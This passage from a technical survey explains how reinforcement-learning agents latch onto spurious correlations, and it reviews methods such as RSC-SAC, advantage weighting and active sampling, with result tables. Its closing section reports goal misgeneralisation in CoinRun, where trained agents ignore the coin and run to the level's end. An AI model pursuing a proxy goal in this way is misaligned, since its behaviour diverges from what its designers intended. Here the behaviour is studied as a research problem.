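Methods that use masks or graphs need a set of variables to select from. In a camera image, no single pixel represents traffic, so a network has to compress the image into a few learned numbers, called latent variables. These may not correspond to causal variables, which is a serious objection to this approach.

Suppose an encoder represents brightness B and traffic D by their sum z₁ = B + D and their difference z₂ = B − D. This loses no information, but recovering the traffic, D = (z₁ − z₂)/2, now requires both latents. A mask that drops either latent loses the traffic, and a mask that keeps both also keeps the brightness, so no mask gives the right policy.

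The problem is worse when variables are perfectly correlated. In the nominal driving data, traffic always equals 0.125 + 0.75 × brightness, so an encoder can store one number and reconstruct both. That number cannot represent heavy traffic at night, and no mask applied later can separate traffic from brightness.

de Haan and colleagues measured the effect of mixing by rotating the three-number state of MountainCar, so that each new number combined all the old ones. The reward after 30 episodes of running the policies fell from −137 to −145, and after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165. For the Atari images, they used a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose training encourages separate latents for separate features. In Pong, this worked well enough that changing the latents marked as irrelevant altered the symbol on the screen but left the ball and paddles in place.

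Methods such as DBC and invariant prediction instead learn a summary that excludes the misleading information, so they don't need one latent per cause. This avoids the problem of naming variables, but the data must still include situations in which the misleading feature and the real cause differ.

A third approach ties the latents to known quantities during training. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does this in a world model. It inserts a module between the encoder and the network that predicts the next latent state. The module learns a matrix of influences between latents, with a penalty on circular influence. A further loss compares the latents with the simulator's true state, such as object positions and velocities.

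This training provably recovers the correct graph if, among other conditions, the latents match the true state exactly, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is perfect. The theorem therefore answers the objection only where someone can already measure the causal variables. The model needs these measurements only during training, but a system trained on ordinary video would not have them even then.

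### Causal world models under test

Ding, Lai and colleagues tested the module on eight kinds of world model in four simulated domains. They changed a variable in the simulator, such as the velocity of an orbiting body, and simulated the next image. They then checked whether the model's prediction was closer to this image's code than to the other candidates' codes.

In the orbiting-bodies domain, the share of correct matches rose from 11 to 41 per cent for one model. Across all 32 combinations of model and domain, the share rose in 21, fell in 10 and stayed the same in one. The module also sometimes made ordinary prediction worse. In the chemistry domain, one model identified the correct next state in 99.5 per cent of cases without the module and in 16.0 per cent with it.

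In a further experiment, with the orbiting bodies, most of the gain seems to have come from parts of the training other than the causal module. One unmodified model scored 11.5 per cent on the changed scenes, and the full method raised this to 31.0 per cent. Training with the same procedure but without the causal module still gave 27.7 per cent.

These experiments test the models in deliberately changed situations, but they measure how well a model identifies the next state. They don't test whether an agent using the model can earn reward after a correlation has broken.

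*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does measure reward. Like CoDA's masks, its method allows influences to depend on context. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. The model assigns each state to one of several learned contexts and uses a separate causal graph for each. An exploring agent earns reward for reaching states where the graph's arrows are uncertain, and it sets variables directly to test whether others respond.

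They tested the model in an environment of interacting coloured objects, some of which became noisy during testing. The table gives results with two noisy objects. Accuracy is for predictions in unfamiliar states when the graph is a fork, and reward is for tasks in which the graph is a chain. FCDL is an earlier method that also learns several graphs.

| Model | Accuracy, fork (%) | Reward, chain |
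|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 63.2 ± 13.9 | 13.8 ± 3.8 |
| FCDL | 57.8 ± 9.9 | 11.2 ± 3.5 |
| Ordinary dense network | 31.1 ± 1.7 | 7.4 ± 0.7 |

CDL, with its single graph, reached an accuracy of 35.6 per cent. Both methods with context-dependent graphs did far better than the dense network, which supports the use of such graphs. The difference between the two methods is small compared with the spread of their results. Zhao and colleagues gave the models the state variables directly, so the experiment does not show that a system can find the variables in images.

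Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, questions whether the graph is responsible for the gains at all. He studies world models that learn from recordings of several agents. If a car always moves off together with the car beside it, a model may conclude that one movement causes the other, although both drivers are responding to a green light. Ghosh makes the recorded agents act at random part of the time:

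P(a | s) = (1 − σ) π_expert(a | s) + σ ζ(a)

Here ζ is a random choice of action that is independent of the agents' intentions, and σ is the share of random behavior. He derives an error bound for new policies that is proportional to 1/√σ, so quadrupling σ halves the bound. In three coordination tasks, more randomness reduced the error under adversarial policies by up to a factor of 100.

Ghosh pooled 1,240 trained models and found that those with more accurate causal graphs made better predictions. This association disappeared among models whose training data had the same amount of randomness (σ), because randomness had improved both the graphs and the predictions. Models with and without a graph did equally well when trained on the same data. A graph did help when the agents could observe only part of the state and when the layout of the environment changed, but an incorrect graph was worse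 than none.

This result concerns confounding by the agents' intentions. Random actions can remove that kind of confounding, but not the link between brightness and traffic.

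## Perturbing the hidden common cause

The car cannot change the daily cycle that links brightness to traffic, but an engineer can train the car to withstand changes in that cycle. Ding and colleagues, whose driving and robot tasks have served as examples so far, combine the three approaches described above. They optimise for the worst case over changes in the hidden common cause, rather than over separate changes to each part of the state. They generate the experience that training lacks and use a learned causal graph to compute its outcomes.

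### The state-confounded MDP

A state-confounded MDP (SC-MDP) adds a hidden variable c, the confounder, to the ordinary MDP. At each step the environment draws c from a distribution P^c, and each component i of the next state then follows

s′ᵢ ~ Pᵢ( · | s, a, c )

Every state component depends on the same draw of c, so two components can be correlated even if neither influences the other. In the driving example, c includes the sun and human activity, and the components include brightness and traffic. The reward r(s, a) does not depend directly on c. Human activity makes fast driving dangerous only because it puts cars on the road, and the cars are part of the state.

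The robust version (RSC-MDP) lets the distribution of the confounder change. Its uncertainty set 𝒰 contains every distribution within a distance σ of P^c, and the policy must do well under the worst of them:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒰} E[ Σₖ r(sₖ, aₖ) ], with cₖ drawn from P

Suppose the usual pairing of light and traffic reverses with probability q, so that nights are busy and days are quiet. In the nominal environment q is 0, and with the earlier rewards (10 or −100 for driving fast, 4 for driving slowly) both the brightness policy and the traffic policy average 7. When the pairing reverses, the brightness policy earns −100 at night and 4 by day, an average of −48. If the set allows q to reach 0.2, the brightness policy's worst-case average is 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 48 = −4, while the traffic policy still averages 7. The traffic policy therefore has the higher worst-case average for any radius above zero,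 whereas the two policies tie under the ordinary objective.

This uncertainty set, unlike a rectangular one, keeps the link between the components of the state, because changing the distribution of c affects them all together. It treats time steps separately, so the distribution can be at its worst at one step regardless of what it is at the next. A cause that lasts a whole drive can still fit this description if the first draw of c sets the light and the traffic, and both then persist in the state.

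Ding and colleagues prove that every RSC-MDP has at least one policy that is best in all states. An SA-MDP, where the agent receives false observations, may not have one. In an RSC-MDP, the road really is busy and the agent observes it correctly. An RSC-MDP also differs from a contextual MDP, where a hidden context stays fixed for the whole episode and the aim is to match the best policy for each context. The aim in an RSC-MDP is to find one policy that does not depend on c.

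The definition is hard to apply in practice because the worst case depends on what each value of c would do to the state, including values that never occurred in training. Ding and colleagues note that every ordinary MDP can be represented by at least one SC-MDP. Usually there are many. If no special event occurred during training, a model in which events fill the streets at night fits the data as well as one in which events only change the weather. The two models have the same nominal environment but different worst cases, so the nominal data alone can't determine which robust policy is right.

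### What the comparison theorem proves

A second theorem compares the best policy for an RSC-MDP with the best policy for an ordinary robust MDP. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, an episode has T ≥ 2 steps, and total variation distance measures both uncertainty sets. For any confounder radius σ₂ above 1/2, the theorem states that there are RSC-MDPs in which

V(best RSC-MDP policy) − V(best robust-MDP policy) ≥ T/8

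whatever radius the robust MDP uses. Both values are worst cases over the confounder's distribution. The gap is at least an eighth of the largest possible total reward.

The proof uses an example whose state has two binary components. The agent starts in state (0, 0) and chooses an action a, which is 0 or 1. The hidden variable c sets the first component, the action sets the second, and the state then stays at (c, a) until the end. The agent earns a reward of 1 at each step when the components match and 0 when they differ, so it has to guess c. In training, c is always 0.

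In an episode of 101 steps, a policy that always guesses 0 earns 101 in training. If c is 1 three quarters of the time, the same policy averages 1 + 100 × 1/4 = 26. A policy that guesses at random averages 51 whatever the distribution of c. With a confounder radius of 3/4, the best RSC-MDP policy is therefore the random guess, which is ahead by 25 in the worst case. The robust MDP always guesses 0. It lets the outcome of each action deteriorate by the same amount, so the action that is better in training remains better. (With a radius of exactly 1, all its actions tie.)

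The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also concerns large shifts, since a radius above 1/2 means that a value of c never seen in training may occur more than half the time. For any radius up to 1/2, guessing 0 is still the best policy in this example, and the gap disappears.

The published proof also has a flaw for radii between 1/2 and 3/4. It uses a distribution in which c is 1 three quarters of the time, which a radius below 3/4 does not allow. With a radius of 0.6 and 101 steps, the gap in the example is 10, less than the theorem's lower bound of 12.6. A different example repairs most of this flaw. If action 1 leads to a reward of 0.9 per step whatever c is, a robust MDP with any radius below 1 still chooses action 0, whose worst case is below 0.5 per step. The gap is then more than 0.4(T − 1), which exceeds T/8.

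More importantly, the agent in the proof has no misleading feature to rely on, because it acts before observing anything about c. The car, in contrast, can observe the traffic before choosing a speed. The theorem shows that guarding against the wrong set of changes can greatly reduce performance, but not that training will make an agent give up a shortcut. The driving calculation above illustrates how training could do this.

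### How RSC-SAC works

Solving an RSC-MDP exactly would require the confounder and the true causal graph, and the agent has neither. Ding and colleagues therefore wrote an approximate algorithm, RSC-SAC, which feeds altered data to the standard SAC algorithm:

1. The agent acts in the nominal environment and stores each transition in a buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch from the buffer and selects a share β of it at random.
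3. In each selected transition, it picks one component of the state at random and replaces its value with the value from another record.
4. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward from the altered state and the recorded action. These predictions replace the recorded outcome.
5. The algorithm updates the model and its causal graph, then trains SAC on the mixture of recorded and altered transitions.

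Step 3 needs a rule for choosing the other record. To alter component i of state s, the algorithm takes the record k with the largest ratio

(sᵢ − sₖ,ᵢ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sⱼ − sₖ,ⱼ)²

The numerator favours a record with a very different value of the component. The denominator favours one that resembles s in everything else.

Take a busy day with brightness 1.0 and traffic 0.9, and suppose that the algorithm alters the brightness. The batch offers three other records:

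| Record (brightness, traffic) | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.81 / 0.49 | 1.65 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.64 / 0.01 | 64 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 / 0.64 | 0.016 |

The rule selects the second record, so the new state is (0.2, 0.9), a busy night. But that record is already close to a busy night, and the nominal Brightness task contains no busy nights. Without that record, the rule would select the quiet night (0.1, 0.2), and the new state would be (0.1, 0.9). The rule can therefore create a busy night from records that contain only busy days and quiet nights.

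It does not always do so. If the batch also contained another busy day, slightly darker, at (0.9, 0.88), its ratio would be 0.01/0.0004 = 25. This is higher than the quiet night's 1.65, so the algorithm would only dim the day a little. The rule works best when a feature takes just a few distinct values, such as the red and green of the cube in Lift. Another red cube then has a numerator of zero, so the algorithm won't choose it.

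Because the algorithm chooses the component at random, most swaps are also unrelated to the spurious correlation. The Brightness task has 24 state components and a batch size of 256. If brightness occupies one component and β is 50 per cent, the algorithm changes the brightness in about five transitions per batch.

### The model inside the algorithm

The learned model has to predict what happens on a busy night that it has never seen. An ordinary network mixes all its inputs in the first layer, and a causal graph could not separate them afterwards. RSC-SAC's model instead encodes each input separately. A matrix G of zeros and ones, with one row per input and one column per output, selects which encoded inputs contribute to each prediction. A decoder then turns each selection into one component of the next state or into the reward. Training reduces

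‖s′ − ŝ′‖² + (r − r̂)² + λ‖G‖ₚ

where ŝ′ and r̂ are the predictions. The last term grows with the number of arrows in the graph, so the model keeps an arrow only if it improves the predictions enough. The weight λ is 0.1 in the driving tasks and 0.01 in the robot tasks.

The results depend on whether the graph keeps the right arrows. Suppose that brightness and traffic were each a single binary variable and always matched. An arrow from brightness to the reward would then predict as well as an arrow from traffic and have the same penalty. If training kept the arrow from brightness instead, the model would give a generated busy night the reward for an empty road. The policy would receive a reward of 10 for driving fast into traffic, and the added data would strengthen the shortcut.

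Ding and colleagues' tasks are probably easier than this, because the true cause contains more detail than the misleading feature. Brightness can indicate that vehicles are nearby, but not their positions, which collisions depend on. In Lift, the cube's colour indicates which side of the table it is on, but the gripper needs its exact position. Once the model has the detailed variable, the coarse one adds nothing, and the penalty removes it. The penalty could not remove a misleading feature in this way if it were as detailed as the true cause.

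Ding and colleagues plotted generated trajectories for Lift to check what the graph contributes. In the collected data, the green cube appears mainly on the left, and data generated without swaps reproduced that pattern. With swaps, both colours appeared on both sides, whether or not the graph was used. The positions stayed realistic with the graph, but without it they no longer followed the distribution in the original data.

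RSC-SAC's generated transitions are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, because the algorithm never infers the noise of the recorded step. In the earlier braking example, a model trained on squared error would predict the average speed of 11 instead of the counterfactual 10.5. This difference matters little when the aim is to cover missing combinations. RSC-SAC also has no equivalent of CoDA's final check, which discards a recombined state if its parts would interact.

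### Results on the eight tasks

Ding and colleagues compared RSC-SAC with plain SAC and six other methods, all of which they built on SAC. RMDP-G and RMDP-U add Gaussian and uniform noise to the states. ATLA trains against a learned adversary, DBC groups states by their rewards and futures, and MoCoDA generates recombined transitions with a factored model. Active, a 2023 method by Gupta and colleagues, concentrates training on transitions the agent is uncertain about.

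The table gives average rewards in the shifted environments, normalized so that SAC's reward in the nominal version of each task is 1.00. The first four tasks have distraction correlations and the last four have composition correlations.

| Method | Brightness | CarType | Lift | Wipe | Stack | Door | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
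| RMDP-G | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| RMDP-U | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ATLA | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| DBC | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Active | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MoCoDA | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

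RSC-SAC did best on every task. Its lead was largest on Behavior, where every other method scored between 0.13 and 0.16. Its weakest results were on Stack and Door, two robot tasks with composition correlations, where its scores also varied a good deal (by 0.20 and 0.17).

A score above 1.00 means that RSC-SAC earned more reward in the shifted environment than SAC did in the nominal one, which is possible if the shifted version of the task is easier. None of the compared agents trained in the shifted environments, so the table does not show how much reward was available there.

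The next table gives rewards in the nominal environment for four of the tasks, followed by averages over all eight.

| Method | Brightness | CarType | Lift | Door | Average, nominal | Average, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| RMDP-G | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| RMDP-U | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| ATLA | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
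| DBC | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Active | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| MoCoDA | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

RSC-SAC lost very little nominal reward. On average, none of the six other methods did better than plain SAC in the shifted environments. Ding and colleagues found it surprising that the methods trained for robustness to small perturbations often lost more reward than SAC. They suggest that the samples these methods generate can harm the policy when the test lies outside the uncertainty set. The driving calculations for small perturbations lead to a similar expectation, because noise in every input makes traffic harder to read without making brightness less useful.

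Some of the comparisons are weak evidence about the methods. DBC earned 0.01 on Door in the nominal environment, so it had not learned the task, and its score in the shifted environment can't measure robustness. Its designers developed it for camera images, while these tasks supply short lists of numbers. Ding and colleagues gave MoCoDA an approximate causal graph in place of a designer's parent sets, and it lost about a third of the nominal reward. Its generated data may have been wrong, and a correct graph could have produced quite different results.

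Despite their names, the two RMDP baselines add random noise rather than search for a worst case, so their results do not test the robust-MDP policies that the theorem describes.

### Which parts of the method matter

Ding and colleagues removed parts of RSC-SAC on three tasks. The table repeats plain SAC for comparison.

| Version | Lift | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
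| No learned model | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Model without the causal graph | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| No confounder step | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Full RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The version without a learned model swaps a state component but keeps the recorded next state and reward. This is harmless if the component is irrelevant, as a cube's colour is to the reward for lifting it, but otherwise the recorded outcome is wrong for the new state. The swaps alone still scored higher than plain SAC on all three tasks, though the spreads of the results overlap on Lift and Crossing.

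A model without the graph was hardly better than no model. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the model retaining many of the spurious correlations from the training data.

Removing the confounder step reduced performance the least, and the difference is clear only on Behavior. This is awkward for a method whose theory centres on the confounder, but the result is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain whether this version altered the states in a simpler way or left them unaltered.

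Using fewer inputs does not explain the results either, because adding the first-layer penalty to plain SAC did not help with composition correlations. RSC-SAC did well on composition tasks too, most plausibly because its altered data contained the missing combinations.

RSC-SAC worked well in both environments when β, the share of altered data, was between about 20 and 70 per cent. Within that range, more altered data made the policy more robust but gradually reduced its nominal reward. Above 80 per cent, performance collapsed, which Ding and colleagues attribute to an overly conservative policy. Another possible reason is that the agent was then learning mostly from the model's predictions about states that had never occurred, with few real transitions to correct them.

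A further test added Gaussian noise to the Lift environment. With a standard deviation of 0.01, RSC-SAC scored 0.94, plain SAC scored 0.77, and an RMDP agent trained with noise of that size scored 0.96. With a standard deviation of 0.1, RSC-SAC scored 0.44 and plain SAC 0.46. In this one task, RSC-SAC's protection against a broken correlation also gave some protection against small noise, but none against large noise.

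### Where the algorithm departs from the theory

On their conference poster, Ding and colleagues describe the algorithm as mimicking the uncertainty set around an unknown confounder, but it does so only loosely. RSC-SAC never estimates the confounder or its distribution. Each swap alters one component, whereas a real change in c would usually alter several at once, as when a festival brings more cars, more pedestrians and slower traffic. The algorithm also trains on an average over recorded and altered data, with β in place of the radius σ, instead of searching for a worst case. The two theorems therefore give no guarantee for the policy that RSC-SAC produces.

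The swaps also break genuine correlations, not only spurious ones. If the state includes the number of vehicles ahead and the distance to the nearest one, a swap could change the number to zero while leaving the distance at eight metres, which is impossible. The selection rule makes such states more likely in one respect, since its ratio is largest where a component departs furthest from its usual relation to the others. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a swap sometimes breaks a true causal link and reduces performance, and they leave the problem to future work.

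In practice, RSC-SAC is closer to counterfactual data augmentation than to robust optimisation. It produces unusual combinations of state components and uses a sparse model to generate plausible outcomes for them. It therefore relies less than CoDA on correctly dividing the state into independent objects, but more on a model that can predict outcomes in situations outside its training data.

The evidence comes from one paper, by Ding and colleagues, who designed both the method and the tasks. Most of the tests reverse the correlation completely, which is the type of shift that swapping components addresses most directly. The states contain 12 to 110 numbers, each with a separate meaning, whereas replacing one pixel in a camera image would not turn day into night. Ding and colleagues suggest that generative models with separate latent variables could extend the approach to images, but this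 would bring back the problem of latents that mix several causes. Independent replication would be easier with the original code, which their project page still listed as "coming soon" in June 2026.

The experiments don't compare RSC-SAC with plain SAC trained under domain randomisation. Carla and Robosuite are simulators, so an engineer could set light and traffic independently and train on the result. Ding and colleagues argue that outside a simulator one usually can't manipulate the environment so freely, and that in a complex system it is hard to decide which variables to randomise. Both are good reasons to want a method that needs only nominal data. Even so, comparing RSC-SAC with an agent trained on properly simulated busy nights would have shown how much of the achievable robustness it recovers from its swaps.

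## Keeping the algorithm simple and changing the data or the training signal

In domain randomisation, the engineer varies the training environment and leaves the algorithm unchanged. The method needs no adversary, learned model or causal graph, but Ding and colleagues did not include it as a comparison in their experiments. Other simple remedies change which experiences the agent trains on, or how much each one counts. All these methods need some cases in which the shortcut fails, and they differ mainly in where those cases come from and how many the agent needs.

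### Scoring an action against the average

Policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO change the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's value Q(s, a) or its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in a given state. Engineers usually prefer it because it makes updates less noisy. Suau argues that it also weakens policy confounding, in which the agent's own behavior makes a necessary feature seem redundant.

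In practice, a network called the critic estimates V. If the critic ignores some variables, it can only give an average over all the visits that look the same to it. Let Φ(s) stand for the variables it keeps. Suau's Theorem 1 then states

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of those visits in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and Q̃ is the average value of all the other combinations. A common combination therefore gets a small weight and a rare one a large weight. The proof only rearranges the average, and the same identity holds for any list of numbers and its mean.

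In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door, but the agent's location usually indicates whether it has the key. Suppose the agent always moves right in the last cell and has the key on 99 per cent of its visits there. A critic that uses only the location estimates a value of 0.99.

| Last cell | Share of visits | Raw value | Advantage | Share × raw value | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
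| With key | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Without key | 0.01 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 | −0.0099 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.99 | 0 |

Training on raw values strongly favours moving right in this cell, and the failures have no effect because their value is 0. Training on advantages encourages moving right with the key and discourages it equally without the key. These two effects cancel for a policy that uses location alone, so the agent can follow both only by using the key variable.

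Suau's calculations show the same pattern. When the policy picks the best action half the time, moving right has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. When it does so 90 per cent of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. The raw values stay at 1 and 0.

### Why the effect depends on sampling

Subtracting V does not change the exact policy gradient, which averages over all the actions the policy might take. Suppose the agent moves right with probability 0.9, and the network sets this probability through a single preference number. Each move to the right then contributes 0.1 times its score to the gradient of that number, and each move to the left contributes −0.9 times its score. Adding a constant c to every score therefore changes the average gradient by 0.9 × 0.1c − 0.1 × 0.9c = 0.

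A small batch may not contain both kinds of move. In five visits to the last cell, the agent has a 59 per cent chance of moving right every time. If it has the key on all five visits, raw values add 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 to the gradient, while advantages of 0.006 add only 0.003. Raw values therefore strengthen the habit quickly before a counterexample arrives, which makes counterexamples rarer.

The theorem assumes that Q comes at least partly from the returns the agent received, which depend on the key even if no network represents it. If a network also estimated Q and ignored the key, the advantage could not reflect the key's effect.

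The advantage function also can't correct for a case that never occurs. If the agent has the key on every visit to the last cell, the critic's estimate is 1 and the advantage of moving right is 0. Training then stops strengthening the habit but doesn't weaken it.

### Tests in three gridworlds

Suau compared raw values with advantages in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and a third gridworld called Diversion. In Diversion, the agent observes its row and column in a two-row grid. The best route stays in the top row, so an agent that follows it can ignore which row it is in. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where it has to avoid a cell that gives a reward of −1.

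PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three gridworlds, while those trained on raw values did poorly in the test versions. REINFORCE gave similar results. Each result averages ten training runs.

Suau also measured how much the agents' action probabilities depended on the variable they needed. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on raw values largely ignored the colour signal after 100,000 steps, except at the start of the maze, while agents trained on advantages used it throughout. The advantage-trained agents also kept varying their routes, whereas the others settled on one route per colour. Some of the benefit may come from the extra counterexamples this variety supplies, as well as from the larger weight on each one.

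These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments by Suau and colleagues, in which PPO failed although it used advantages by default. Suau attributes the failure to the way most versions of PPO normalise the advantages, rescaling each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a batch contains 31 advantages of 0.01 and one of −0.99, normalisation turns them into about 0.18 and −5.6, so the rare case still dominates. But if a batch contains only routine steps with advantages close to zero, normalisation enlarges them to the same overall size. The habit then gets full-sized updates from every batch without a counterexample. In Key2Door, PPO with normalised advantages did poorly in the test version, so switching off normalisation was enough to make it robust.

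Larger batches also helped agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze. Suau's standard batch contained 32 steps. If one visit in a hundred lacks the key, 32 visits have a 27 per cent chance of including such a case. If one in a thousand lacks it, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and the batch would need about 3,000 visits to raise it to 95 per cent. A batch that is large enough early in training may therefore be too small once the policy has improved and visits without the key have become rarer.

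### Keeping older experience and exploring more

On-policy algorithms such as PPO discard their data after each update, so later updates don't use data from the early period when the agent was still exploring. Off-policy algorithms such as DQN keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on a mix of data from many earlier policies. Suau and colleagues found that DQN performed optimally in both versions of all three gridworlds long after it had settled on the best policy.

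DQN and PPO differ in more than the replay buffer, so changing only DQN's buffer gives better evidence of the buffer's effect than comparing the two algorithms. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN remained robust with a buffer of 100,000 transitions, but when the buffer held only the latest 10,000, test performance fell as training continued because the early experience had dropped out. Continuing to take random actions 10 per cent of the time made DQN robust even with the small buffer.

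Random actions also helped PPO, whose performance in the icy maze no longer declined when the environment replaced 20 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones. The same approach failed in Key2Door, where random steps seldom take the agent to the door without the key. Varying the starting position would give the agent that experience directly. If one episode in ten began in the last cell without the key, a policy that used location alone would earn no reward in those episodes. Varied starting positions also accounted for much of the improvement in Wang and Liu's cooking game.

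A robot that explores by acting at random near people can hurt someone. Enough noise also changes which policy is best. For example, a walker that sometimes stumbles should stay further from a cliff edge than one that never does. Suau and colleagues therefore treat these remedies as ways to reduce policy confounding and do not claim to have solved it.

Replaying other people's records is less safe than replaying the agent's own, because other people's records can contain hidden confounding, which DQN does not correct. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem.

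A large buffer doesn't help either if the environment never produces the missing case. SAC also learns from a replay buffer, but it did poorly in Ding and colleagues' shifted environments.

### Exploring to test a causal hypothesis

Most actions in random exploration reveal little about which feature matters. An agent could instead test whether the door opens without the key by going straight to the door without it. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting in the environment. It reports that this strategy avoids confusing causes with correlates better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

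They also find that many algorithms, including some with PAC-MDP guarantees, fall into this confusion if they explore too little. Under such a guarantee, the algorithm will, with high probability, act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The guarantee covers only reward in the training environment, where a policy based on a shortcut may be optimal, so it gives no protection when the correlation no longer holds.

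Hypothesis testing works only for variables that the agent can influence, which excludes light and traffic in the driving example.

### Training more often on rare records

An offline agent can't explore, but it can choose which of its records to train on more often. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) note that large datasets often contain a few cases where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Earlier researchers gave such cases extra weight by hand, but they had to know which correlation was spurious. Gupta and colleagues try to find these cases automatically.

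One method trains several Q-networks on the same data and looks for disagreement among them. Comparing their Q-values directly can be misleading. Suppose one network assigns two actions values of 5 and 7, and another assigns them 15 and 17. The values differ by 10 for each action, but both networks rate the second action 2 higher than the first. The method therefore subtracts each network's own average for the state and measures the variance of the resulting advantages across networks.

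Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm computes a score for each recorded transition from the disagreement between the networks.
2. It divides each score by the total, which gives the probability of drawing that transition.
3. It draws a batch with these probabilities and trains the networks with conservative Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm that discourages actions unlike those in the records.
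4. It recomputes the scores after a set number of updates, because scoring the whole dataset at every step would be expensive.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 driving records show busy nights, and each has 20 times the score of an ordinary record. Busy nights then make up 200/1,190, or about 17 per cent, of the training batches instead of 1 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues tested active sampling on three tasks with image inputs: obeying traffic lights in a gridworld, reaching a goal that usually appeared in the same place in a maze, and driving a racing car whose successive actions were highly correlated. Uniform sampling also reduced causal confusion as training continued, because once a network predicts the common cases well, the rare ones account for more of the remaining error. Active sampling did so with much less training, but the gain depended heavily on how well the networks' disagreement reflected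 real uncertainty.

Some failures blamed on missing data may therefore come from stopping training too early or giving rare records too little weight. It is reasonable to try reweighting before collecting new data or building a generator. But if the records contain no busy nights, reweighting cannot add any. This probably explains why Gupta and colleagues' method did no better than plain SAC on Ding and colleagues' tasks, where the correlation almost always held during training.

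### Moving the coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin, which is the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained PPO agents in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them in levels where the coin was somewhere else.

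The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. Moving right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, and moving right appears to be easier to learn.

The game's program already gave each training level its own layout and obstacles, to prevent agents from memorising a route. This variety taught the agents to handle new obstacles but gave them no information about the coin, because its position relative to the end of the level never changed.

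Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Changing only 2 per cent of the levels made the agents miss the coin far less often in the test, and changing more levels helped further. For comparison, they included how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident while running to the right.

Partial variation can also be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Partial variation worked less well in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where a mouse had to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it continued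 to use the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed in one game is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed in another.

The CoinRun agent's policy and critic had learned different shortcuts. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the policy kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 trials, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. This complicates Suau's analysis, which assigns the policy and the critic the same reduced set of variables.

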